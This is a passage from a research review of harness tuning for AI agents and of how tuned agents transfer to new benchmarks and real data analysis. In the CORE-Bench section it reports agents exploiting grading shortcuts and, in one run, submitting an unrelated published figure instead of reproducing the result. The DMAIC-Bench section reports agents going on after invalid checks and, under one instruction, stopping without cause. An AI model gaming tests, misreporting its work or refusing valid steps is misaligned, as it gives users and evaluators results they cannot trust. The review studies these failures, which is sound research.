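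There is better evidence that TransHarness itself helps. Xia and colleagues also tuned harnesses for three models, starting from both lightweight and mature harnesses, and tested them on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score rose in all twelve combinations, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The average gain was about four points on DeepSWE and three on Terminal-Bench. The twelve results share models and tasks, so they are not independent, but they would rarely all move in the same direction by chance.

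The gain also did not depend on the new tasks resembling the old ones. On DeepSWE, 16 tasks had a combination of requirements that never appeared in the source tasks. With DeepSeek and Mini-SWE, seven of the eleven extra successes came from these 16 tasks. The sample is small, but if the harness were fitted only to the kinds of task it was tuned on, one would expect most of the extra successes to come from the other tasks.

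### Advice that depends on the current task

TransHarness adds short pieces of advice to a harness, each with a trigger that determines when the agent sees it. A model writes each piece by comparing a successful and a failed run of the same task, finding the decision where they diverged and drawing a general principle from it. A second model reviews the result. In one draft, the advice was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer found a run in which the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so the final advice is to fix failures caused by the agent's own change and report the others.

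The system then replays each trigger on recorded runs of other tasks, without running the agent again. It discards advice that would appear in both the successful and the failed run of at least 90% of pairs. It also discards advice that would appear only in the successful run more often than only in the failed one. Finally, another model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis, that the advice does not give away the source task's solution, and that the advice calls for a correction only when a check has failed or the task explicitly requires one.

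On DeepSWE, one such piece of advice appeared after the agent's own tests had passed, and prompted it to check whether those tests covered every requirement. The agent found an untested case, fixed a bug in it, and passed all 43 of the task's tests, compared with 41 for the untuned agent. For the pool question, an equivalent would be a reminder to find out what blanks mean, shown only when the agent is about to drop rows.

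Xia and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them.

| Version of TransHarness | Success on DeepSWE | Rescues | Breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% |
| Advice shown at the first opportunity | 72.6% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| A fixed correction instead of advice to check | 65.5% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| Both of these changes | 66.4% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| No review while writing the advice | 67.3% | 9.4% | 15.3% |

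The version with fixed corrections is the most informative. It acts at the same moments and on the same topics as the complete version, but it prescribes a correction, such as "treat blanks as no", instead of having the agent check the evidence first, as in "before dropping rows, find out what a blank means". It scored 7.7 points below the untuned agent. This is some of the best evidence for the strong claim, and it suggests that prescribing corrections is one cause of the harm. Xia and colleagues built this version for comparison, not to get the best score, but many handwritten prompts contain similar instructions.

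The evidence on timing is weaker, since a difference of 3.8 points could be due to chance. The version without review also had fourteen pieces of advice instead of seven, so some of its loss may come from the extra text.

### Keeping general and benchmark-specific parts apart

A harness tuned on one benchmark usually mixes useful general methods with facts about that benchmark. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two in separate folders. Before each edit, a model judges whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working. If it could, the edit goes in the general folder and must include a way of finding the fact. If the fact is a fixed rule of the grader, the edit goes in the benchmark's folder. The software reverses any edit made outside the chosen folder.

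A separate step checks for misplaced material. It can move a general procedure out of the benchmark's folder, move a fixed fact into that folder, or replace a fixed fact with an instruction to look it up. When the agent moves to another benchmark, it loads only the general folder.

Yu and colleagues tuned harnesses on each of two secure programming benchmarks, SecRepoBench and BaxBench, and ran them on the other without further changes, using Gemini 3.6 Flash. SecRepoBench tasks involve writing a missing piece of code in an existing C or C++ project, while BaxBench tasks involve writing the complete server side of a web application. On both, the code has to work and withstand an attack.

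| Tested on | Untuned | Meta-Harness from the other benchmark | Harmony Harness from the other benchmark | Harmony Harness tuned on these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, 28 tasks | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| SecRepoBench, 30 tasks | 46.7% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |

Meta-Harness did worse than the untuned agent in both directions. It lost the equivalent of one task on BaxBench, which could easily be chance. On SecRepoBench it lost the equivalent of three tasks out of 30, and its code worked less often and was less secure. Harmony Harness gained the equivalent of four tasks on BaxBench and seven on SecRepoBench. Each figure is an average of three runs, and Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

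The Harmony Harness paper attributes the gains to separating general from specific parts, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the harness also has a planner that chooses a different sequence of steps for each task. On held-out SecRepoBench tasks, the untuned agent scored 43.3%. The tuned agent scored 35.0% when the optimizer rewrote the harness as a single block and 58.3% when it edited the parts separately. Adding the planner raised the score to 76.7%. On BaxBench, the tuned agent also used about twice as many tokens per task as the untuned one. A more direct test would move the same harness to a new benchmark twice, once with the old benchmark's folder and once without it.

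One of Yu and colleagues' failures does support the reasoning behind the separation. An optimizer wrote a rule that web servers should, in effect, return the success code unless the specification required another. The rule fixed the task that had prompted it but broke two unrelated ones. They now ban rules of this form, despite the built-in exception.

The tuned Harmony Harness was also tested on CWEval, where each task asks for a single function. It produced code that worked and was secure 87.4% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. This comparison can't show how much the tuning helped, because it doesn't include the untuned version of Harmony Harness.

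### Choosing past experience for each task

Another way to avoid imposing one benchmark's lessons on every task is to choose which lessons to apply to each new task. *MEMOHARNESS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores records of successes and failures during tuning, along with patterns that recur across them. The system gets no feedback on the new task, but it retrieves the most similar records and adjusts the harness before the agent starts. It can change the information in the prompt, tool use, model settings, the sequence of steps, memory and how the final answer is handled.

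In one experiment, researchers tuned three harnesses: one on Terminal-Bench, one on a set of coding contests and one on a set of financial analysis questions. They then tested all three on six other benchmarks, making 18 comparisons. The score rose in eight, stayed the same in nine and fell in one.

| Benchmark | Codex | Tuned on Terminal-Bench | Tuned on financial analysis | Tuned on coding contests |
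|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 81.8% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| HumanEvalFix (repairing code) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 87.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Reasoning-Gym-Easy (puzzles) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| LawBench (legal knowledge) | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 70.6% | 76.5% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

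Huang and colleagues call this selective transfer, but each gain may be only one or two questions. The MMMLU and StrongReject scores are consistent with 33 questions, and the SWE-Bench Pro scores with 17. The table also compares the tuned harnesses with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, rather than with the minimal, tool-free harness from which the search started. Because it compares complete systems, it doesn't measure what tuning added. At most, it suggests that the tuned harnesses did little damage on unfamiliar tasks.

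### Tuning on varied tasks

More source tasks can make an optimizer less likely to mistake a quirk of one task for a general problem. They also give TransHarness more recorded runs for testing its triggers. Xia and colleagues built versions of TransHarness from different numbers of SWE-bench Pro tasks and tested each on DeepSWE.

| Source tasks | Success on DeepSWE | Change from untuned | Rescues | Breakages |
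|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69.9% | −3.2 | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| 50 | 70.8% | −2.4 | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| 75 | 74.3% | +1.2 | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 76.4% | +3.2 | 13.0% | 9.7% |

The version built from 50 tasks rescued more runs than the one built from 100, but it also broke many more. This fits the idea that extra tasks help mainly by exposing bad advice. However, Xia and colleagues used a somewhat different procedure to build the 100-task version than the other three, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole improvement. They also tested only one harness for each number of tasks.

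Another option is to tune a harness on several kinds of task rather than on more tasks of one kind. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes harnesses tuned on five benchmarks at once, which cover command-line work, a simulated phone, old Treasury documents, customer service at a bank and programming. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 12 new tasks from each benchmark, then reads the records of its attempts and rewrites its own harness.

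The starting harness was a single file of 49 lines. With GPT-5.6 Sol, tuning raised the average score on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks used for tuning by 4.95 points (interval 1.5 to 8.6). The tuned harness was then tested on five other benchmarks.

| New benchmark | 49-line harness | Tuned harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of web pages) | 34.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
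| DeepSWE (software features) | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and legal work) | 49.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Claw-Eval (online services, images and dialogue) | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |

The average gain was 12.5 points, nearly all of it from BrowseComp-Plus. A broad search in that benchmark can print tens of millions of characters, and the starting harness passed all of them to the model. The text exceeded the model's limit and ended the run on 65 of 100 tasks. The tuned harness truncates long outputs and solved 57 of those 65. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

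This is real transfer, since the optimizer never saw BrowseComp-Plus, but the starting harness lacked a basic feature that any mature harness would have. The score on APEX-Agents, which tests professional work and is the closest of the five to an analyst's job, barely changed. Still, none of the five scores fell, which is encouraging.

Two more rounds of tuning, mostly on Claw-Eval, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that benchmark's image and video tasks by 10.4 points but lowered its average on the original five benchmarks by 2.7 points. Its score on the simulated phone benchmark fell from 47 to 38. A new rule had made one category of phone tasks impossible to complete. The agent had rerun 20 old tasks in each round to guard against such problems, but the set it read before writing the rule contained no task in that category.

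### Stricter rules for accepting edits

The multi-benchmark system accepts any new harness that runs, without checking whether it scores better than the old one. With a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, this led to a large drop in score. In the first round, Luna added a feature that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long. Some of those messages contained information the agent still needed, including customers' requests, so the agent repeatedly searched for it. Luna misclassified these searches as unnecessary and lowered the limit on retained text in stages, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%, and the average score fell to 9.2 points below that of the starting harness (interval −13.8 to −4.8).

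The held-out tasks came from the benchmarks used for tuning, so the loss isn't due to a change of benchmark. The loss looks more like the result of bad engineering than of overfitting, and comparing the old and new scores would probably have caught it.

Stricter methods check each change for losses as well as gains. Self-Harness does this on two sets of source tasks, one of which the optimizer doesn't use to write its edits. RRSI also considers stability and running cost. But these checks can detect only breakages that occur on the source tasks. In the test by Xia and colleagues, Self-Harness used 1,000 runs and 4.2 billion tokens for checking, yet still broke 13% of runs on DeepSWE. RRSI's rule would have rejected every candidate, preventing any loss but also any gain.

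TransHarness checks the content and timing of its advice instead of rerunning the source tasks. In a separate measurement, it used about 133 million tokens, not counting the 300 original runs that all four methods shared. Content checks can catch an overly specific rule even if it has never caused a failure. But they depend on a model's judgement, which failed in Luna's case, so it makes sense to rerun the source tasks as well.

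### How much do ready-made harnesses differ?

All these experiments assume that the choice of harness noticeably affects success. Among the harnesses companies already use for programming, the effect may be no larger than the variation between runs.

Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a Shandong University study comparing Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and a single tool. The researchers ran two Qwen models on 447 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and five models on its 45 hardest. On the 447 problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within two points of each other, and the researchers judged the two equivalent within a five-point margin.

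On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same harness also changed it on 13%. In the DeepSWE experiment, rescues and breakages together made up 23% of runs for TransHarness and 30% for Meta-Harness. Many of those breakages were probably noise, although the 13% can't be subtracted directly because the models and tasks are different.

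The only clear difference in success was that OpenCode scored up to nine points lower than the other harnesses on the larger set. With one Qwen model, about half of the gap was associated with runs that stopped when the model reached its output limit. Claude Code hit the same limit but automatically prompted the model to continue. Costs varied more than scores, by up to a factor of three for the same model. Claude Code began each task with 16,581 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent with 829. Dickson also describes a Berkeley study of Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness with seven models, in which the harnesses' success rates differed by only a few points.

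METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in a February 2026 note. It compared commercial harnesses with its own general ones by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that an agent completes about half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. METR then resampled the results many times to estimate the role of chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

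The comparison may slightly favour METR's harnesses. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with the harness that seemed better for its model. METR also notes that its set-up for the commercial products was somewhat rough. It ruled out a shortage of tokens as a handicap for Claude Code by giving it four times as many, which barely changed the result.

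METR's explanation is that it used the harnesses in a setting they weren't designed for. Companies design Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without anyone present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its to-do list to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again.

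The harness still matters. According to Dickson, the Shandong researchers cite a case in which the same harness and model scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A harness can ruin an agent's performance if it cuts off the model's output, overflows its memory or fails to deliver the answer. Once it avoids these failures, further changes seem to make little difference on standard programming tasks. That may not hold for other work. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, switching harnesses had a much larger effect.

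## Agents on real data analysis and research reproduction

An agent can write bug-free code and still get a data analysis wrong, so its score on a programming benchmark only roughly predicts how well it will analyze a company's sales figures. Data analysis benchmarks are closer to an analyst's real work, but most leave out the parts that are hardest to grade.

### What a benchmark question leaves out

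A benchmark version of the pool question might read, "How much does a pool add to a home's price, adjusting for size and location?" In practice, a builder is more likely to ask whether to put pools in forty new houses. The analyst has to turn that into a question that data can answer, perhaps by comparing the resale premium with the cost of construction. She has to check whether the pool column is reliable and whether it meant the same thing every year. Then she has to choose a method. She could fit a regression, match similar homes with and without pools, or compare the sale prices of the same homes before and after their owners added pools. All three are defensible, and they may give different answers. She might also conclude that the data can't answer the question, because every house with a pool is in one expensive district.

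Benchmark designers usually make most of the analytical choices in advance. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) says that many existing biology benchmarks start from a cleaned dataset and a detailed prompt, and test one narrow step with an answer that is easy to check. This is reasonable because a grader can't fairly mark a question that has several defensible answers.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey data-analysis agents in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*. They stress that mistakes in analysis often produce no error message, and they call these silent failures. For example, code that compares average house prices without adjusting for size runs without errors. They also point out that a repair is hard to reuse because it usually depends on the columns and layout of one dataset, and they list the lack of transfer of experience between tasks as an open problem. Benchmark tuning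 is an attempt at this kind of transfer.

Benchmarks also cover a small range of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. CORE-Bench, the best-known benchmark of research reproduction, covered three of 23 job families (13.0%) and two of 41 skills (4.9%). These figures measure breadth rather than realism, since a benchmark about a single job could still represent that job accurately.

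### CORE-Bench and the harness swap

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce results from a published paper. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks based on papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets the paper's code, data and README file, but no instructions for running the code. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as the value of a statistic.

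The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models under the same conditions, built a harness called CORE-Agent for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent in late 2025. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding harness, where it scored 78%. The HAL team reported this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with results for three other models.

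| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a single run for each of these Claude Code scores. Each task is worth 2.2 points, so Opus 4.1 solved four more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, while the gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks.

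Carlini also found that the grader had rejected correct answers. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval calculated from those runs. When the three runs agreed exactly, the interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. The HAL team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected, and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. That raised the score to 95%, with two failures, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The 95% score isn't comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%, because the leaderboard shows a hand-corrected score only for the Claude Code run.

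The HAL team was unsure why the purpose-built harness did so much worse. It suggested that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Under either explanation, CORE-Agent had gone out of date, much as a tuned prompt can when the developer changes the model. CORE-Agent fell behind on the benchmark it was built for, so the result isn't an example of a gain failing to carry over to new tasks. The two harnesses also differ in almost every part, so swapping them can't show what CORE-Agent's benchmark-specific instructions contributed.

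### Shortcuts and a corrected benchmark

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 45 original tasks for *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They read records of strong agents' runs, using a language model to flag suspicious steps, and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, and only 14 had neither.

Shortcuts in some questions let the agent get the right answer without reproducing anything. One question was about the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Another needed a count that an agent could get by counting the rows marked TRUE in a file supplied with the code. Nobody had noticed these shortcuts because earlier agents rarely got far enough to exploit them.

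Shortcuts like these are a particular danger for tuning because an optimizer given only final answers can't distinguish a harness that reruns the analysis from one that searches the folder for saved results. Searching for saved results would also raise scores on held-out tasks with the same weakness, as searching for the grader's script can on Terminal-Bench. But it would defeat the purpose of a real reproduction, where the analyst is trying to check those results.

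Nadgir and colleagues revised CORE-Bench by removing 16 tasks, correcting 15 and adding ten. They then compared several harnesses with the same models on the resulting 39-task benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Model company's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
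| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |

The best overall score came from CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6, a newer model than Opus 4.5, which had earlier done better with Claude Code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CORE-Agent's instructions hold back stronger models in general. But CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task, compared with 45 minutes for the others, and the reasoning settings also differed. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 16 tasks to three. The tasks and the grading had both changed, so it isn't clear how much of the original gap came from the harness.

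With GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent scored about 44 points below Codex. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of CORE-Agent's trouble to how it responded to failures. Across all harnesses, runs that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, while runs that abandoned the paper's code and wrote a replacement succeeded 68% of the time. Harder tasks probably lead to more rewrites, but the difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. Codex runs used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent runs 49%. In one CORE-Agent run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of broken links, so it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In Codex, the same model ran the code, diagnosed a crash, changed one setting and got the right answer.

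General-purpose harnesses can also change without warning. With GPT-5.1, one version of Codex scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench v1.1 than a later version, which made much shorter attempts.

### Papers from other fields

CORE-Bench draws on three broad fields, and researchers in different disciplines organize their code differently and use different software. To test whether agents still score high when the field changes, Nadgir and colleagues put together 19 tasks in the same format: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They ran 12 versions of a Codex agent that differed in model, reasoning settings and number of helper agents.

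The scores ranged from 84% to 100%. Average accuracy across the 12 versions was 94.0% on CORE-Bench v1.1 and 90.8% on the new tasks. Each new task accounts for more than five percentage points, so the 3.2-point drop is well within noise. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect scores carry over to other disciplines.

Results on the new tasks may make these agents look slightly better than they are. After the 12 runs, Nadgir and colleagues examined the tasks that agents had failed, removed five of them as faulty and regraded another. They had good reasons, but removing failed tasks can only raise the score. The new tasks also kept the old format, with questions about specific outputs from code supplied with a paper.

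The experiment also doesn't show whether tuning helps or harms. Codex is a general-purpose harness, so we can't infer from its success in other fields how a harness built for CORE-Bench would perform there. Nadgir and colleagues used CORE-Agent to check early versions of the new tasks but report no score for it on the final set.

In a test closer to real work, five of the researchers also tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex. They did not limit the list to papers that others had already reproduced. The sessions by hand took 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. After the initial setup, the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. For eight of the ten machine-learning papers, at least one attempt, by hand or with the agent, matched the published figure. The study measured speed, not accuracy, and the participants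 knew when they were using the agent, but it suggests that the skill behind the benchmark scores is useful on papers outside the benchmark.

Reproduction is an unusually well-defined kind of analysis because the original researchers have already chosen the question, cleaned the data and settled on a method. The HAL team notes that CORE-Bench is easier than reproducing a whole paper because it covers only selected results and code that runs in under 45 minutes.

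### Benchmarks that put the judgement back

Several recent benchmarks leave more of the analyst's decisions to the agent. Their scores vary enormously, partly because they grade different things.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 problems in genetics and related fields, with simulated data | The right final estimate | 31.5% |
| scBench-Long | 21 questions from single-cell biology studies | The right scientific conclusion | 25.4% |
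| BioAgent Bench | 10 standard bioinformatics pipelines | Completing the required steps | 100% |
| DMAIC-Bench | 97 industrial quality-control tasks | Continuing or stopping as the data warrant, among other things | See below |

In GeneBench-Pro, the agent gets messy data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. It must work out how to clean the data and which method to use, and an early mistake will make the final estimate wrong. Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, simulated all the data so that they could control the right answer. They designed each problem so that clues in the data rule out every approach but one, and checked that plausible wrong approaches give clearly different answers. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems.

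In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems and its more expensive Pro version solved 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company, solved 16.0%. Li and Ho found that agents often noticed a warning sign in the data but then continued with an analysis that ignored it. The simulated data make grading reliable, but they omit the ambiguity of real analysis, where the evidence often supports two or three methods.

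The tasks in scBench-Long come from published studies of individual cells, including studies of melanoma and lethal COVID-19. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* explains that the developers kept a task only if they could reproduce the study's conclusion from the data supplied to the agent. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs. Agents often found the right cells or genes but drew the wrong conclusion. In the melanoma tasks, many relied on well-known markers of immune activity when the data supported a different conclusion.

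Results also varied with the harness here. Opus 4.8 passed 13 runs with a harness called PI and 16 with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 passed six with PI and two with Codex. Gaps this small could be chance, and only Opus 4.8 did better with its own developer's harness.

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on similar-sounding work. Its ten tasks include finding genetic variants and identifying the species in a sample. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of every pipeline, and three other models completed more than 90%. But Fa and colleagues told their grader, a language model, to weight evidence that the agent had finished the pipeline more heavily than numerical accuracy.

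In other tests, they ran GPT-5.2 four times on the same tasks and compared the lists of genes or biological pathways it produced. On average, two runs shared only 43% of the items that appeared in either, so an agent could have a perfect completion score and still give a different answer each time. When they corrupted an input file, the agent noticed in seven of ten tasks, and in two tasks it wrongly used a decoy file.

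### Knowing when to stop

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent recognizes when the data can't support the next step of an analysis. Its tasks are based on Lean Six Sigma, a method of industrial quality control with explicit rules about when an analysis is valid. For example, before comparing the output of several machines, an engineer checks the measuring instrument. If the instrument accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements, or distinguishes fewer than five levels, the comparison is invalid. The benchmark includes matching versions of the tasks in which the data pass or fail the same check, so an agent can't do well by always continuing or always stopping.

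Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the data passed and 19% of the time when they failed. In 272 decisions, the agent reported a correct value showing that it should not go on, but it made the wrong choice anyway in 201 of them. The scoring behind the 19% is somewhat harsh, because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% of those decisions (interval 31% to 61%) led to a claim or recommendation based on invalid evidence.

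Peng and colleagues then told the agents that stopping was allowed. For the highest-scoring agent, the share of correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% when the data failed a check, but fell from 82% to 67% when the data passed. The benchmark has 52 decisions where the data fail and 248 where they pass, so the instruction produced about 29 more correct decisions to stop and about 37 fewer correct decisions to continue. A single change to a prompt caused both rescues and breakages, though Peng and colleagues weren't tuning the agent to raise its score.

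If the same rates held elsewhere, the instruction would increase the number of correct decisions only where more than about 21% of checks fail. A developer who tuned the agent on datasets that often fail checks would keep the instruction, and a company using that agent on clean data would find that it often stops for no reason. The company might still prefer this if a wrong conclusion does more harm than a delay. The effect varied between models. With Claude Fable 5.1, the share of correct decisions rose from 17% to 44% on failed checks and did not fall on passed checks.

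### Why a low score is not evidence of overfitting

One model family scores over 90% on CORE-Bench and about 30% on GeneBench-Pro. We can't tell whether this difference reflects an adaptation gap caused by overfitting to CORE-Bench, because the comparison doesn't include an untuned agent.

The tasks in GeneBench-Pro may simply be harder. Suppose a problem requires six decisions that each affect the final answer, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the agent will solve only 26% of the problems, even if tuning did no harm. On a benchmark that gives credit for each decision, the same agent would score 80%. Such a difference in grading could explain much of the gap between scBench-Long and BioAgent Bench.

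Scores on GeneBench-Pro have also risen quickly with newer models, from 4.9% for GPT-5.2 to 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and Ho published only ten of the problems, so developers are unlikely to have achieved this by tuning harnesses to the questions. The rise suggests that earlier models lacked some of the necessary skill and that newer ones are acquiring it. A particular harness could still do harm, but only a comparison with and without the tuning could show this.

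### Tuned and untuned agents on data analysis

Very few studies of data analysis compare a tuned agent with an untuned one. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested a harness tuned on financial analysis without making this comparison. Two recent studies do make it, but on other benchmark tasks rather than new real-world analyses.

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six ways of producing "skills", which are written procedures or pieces of code that an agent loads before it starts a task. Five of the methods keep rewriting a skill after practice on training tasks, and in the sixth the model writes the skill once. All six used Qwen3-Coder-480B. Four of the six benchmarks involve data: editing spreadsheets, analysing clinical trials in the programming language R, analysing genetic data in R, and making scientific visualizations. The test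 tasks were new but of the same kind as the training tasks.

In 21 of the 36 results from the six methods on six benchmarks, the skill beat the untuned agent on the training tasks. Five of those 21 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. On the genetic data, no method beat the untuned agent on the test tasks. On spreadsheets, every method scored between 17.5 and 30 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks. The untuned agent also dropped by 15 points, so at least half of each method's drop came from harder test tasks.

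Ten of the 36 test scores were below the untuned agent's, but most of these losses are weak evidence for the strong claim. Only two came from skills that had improved the training score. The other eight came from skills that hadn't beaten the untuned agent even in training, so a developer who compared the training scores with and without each skill would have thrown them away. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of the losses are probably noise.

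Piao and colleagues followed two edits from the same run on the R benchmark, and these show how a gain can reverse.

| Edit to the skill | Change on training tasks | Change on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Added general checks, such as counting rows and columns | +2.5 points | +10 points |
| Changed "create summary files when required" to "always create" them | +5 points | −5 points |

The second edit brought the larger training gain but did worse on new tasks, where it applied one task's requirement to all of them. This is the same kind of mistake as "treat blanks as no". The loss equals only about two tasks out of 40, so the edit's wording is stronger evidence of the mistake than the score is.

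Such edits are also hard to spot by reading them. Piao and colleagues had a language model predict the effects of 45 single edits. Its predictions correlated modestly with the real results on spreadsheets (0.39) and hardly at all on the R tasks. The model did much better at ranking finished skills, agreeing with the test scores on 108 of 126 pairs.

Piao and colleagues' own method, GSO, keeps only a general guide to writing skills and has the model write a new skill for each task, using that task's files and instructions. During training, GSO accepts a change to the guide only if the change fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks. GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks, beating the next best method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Some of its lead may come from an extra attempt, because GSO checks its own output and may try again, which the other methods couldn't do.

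The second study took notes written from an agent's attempts at one set of questions and used them on different benchmarks. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) aimed to help data-analysis agents make better use of charts. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt business-data questions several times, sometimes with a preference for text and sometimes for charts. Another agent compared the attempts and wrote notes on which analyses to run, how to check them and when a chart would help. It proposed 30 updates to the notes, and the system accepted the eight that raised the score on a small validation set.

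They then froze the notes and ran four models on three other benchmarks, with and without the notes. Everything else about the agent stayed the same.

| New benchmark | Average without notes | Average with notes | Gain for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAComp-DA (analytical reports from databases) | 69.9 | 73.0 | 1.7 to 5.5 |
| DDR-Bench (open-ended exploration of company filings) | 55.7 | 58.7 | 1.2 to 5.5 |
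| DSBench (spreadsheet questions with exact answers) | 85.9 | 86.9 | 0.1 to 2.0 |

All 12 scores rose. This is the best evidence that experience from one set of data-analysis tasks can help on others, although Wang, Weng and colleagues give no margins of error and the smallest gains could easily be noise. The gains were much smaller than the rise on the validation set, from 72.5 to 85.4. But the scales differ, and part of the validation rise was probably luck because each round used only 12 tasks.

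Some of the improvement on DAComp-DA came from better presentation. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had rarely drawn charts before, gained 20 points for visualization but less than five for accuracy, which would matter more to an analyst's client.

The notes may have transferred well because they covered general choices, such as when to plot a trend over time, and because the agent looked up only the ones that seemed relevant. Many of the skills Piao and colleagues tested instead applied fixed rules to every task. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so this is only a plausible explanation for their different results.

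These two studies provide only limited evidence about real analytic work, though other studies with an untuned comparison may exist. Even DAComp-DA, where the agent writes an open-ended report, has set questions, a supplied database and a fixed scoring guide. Neither study gave a tuned and an untuned agent the same new dataset from someone who needed an answer and then checked which analysis was sound.

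## How to design a test of transfer to real analytic work

The missing comparison is easiest to plan around a particular case. Suppose a software company has tuned an agent on 200 spreadsheet questions, raising its score from 65% to 80%. A large hospital is considering the agent for its monthly reports on waiting times, infections and readmissions. It could instead use the untuned version, which is cheaper.

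### The protocol

1. Name the population of analyses that the claim is about. The hospital might choose every analysis that a manager requests between January and June, including those where the right answer is that the data are inadequate. Otherwise the testers may pick analyses that are easy to grade and apply the result to ones that aren't.

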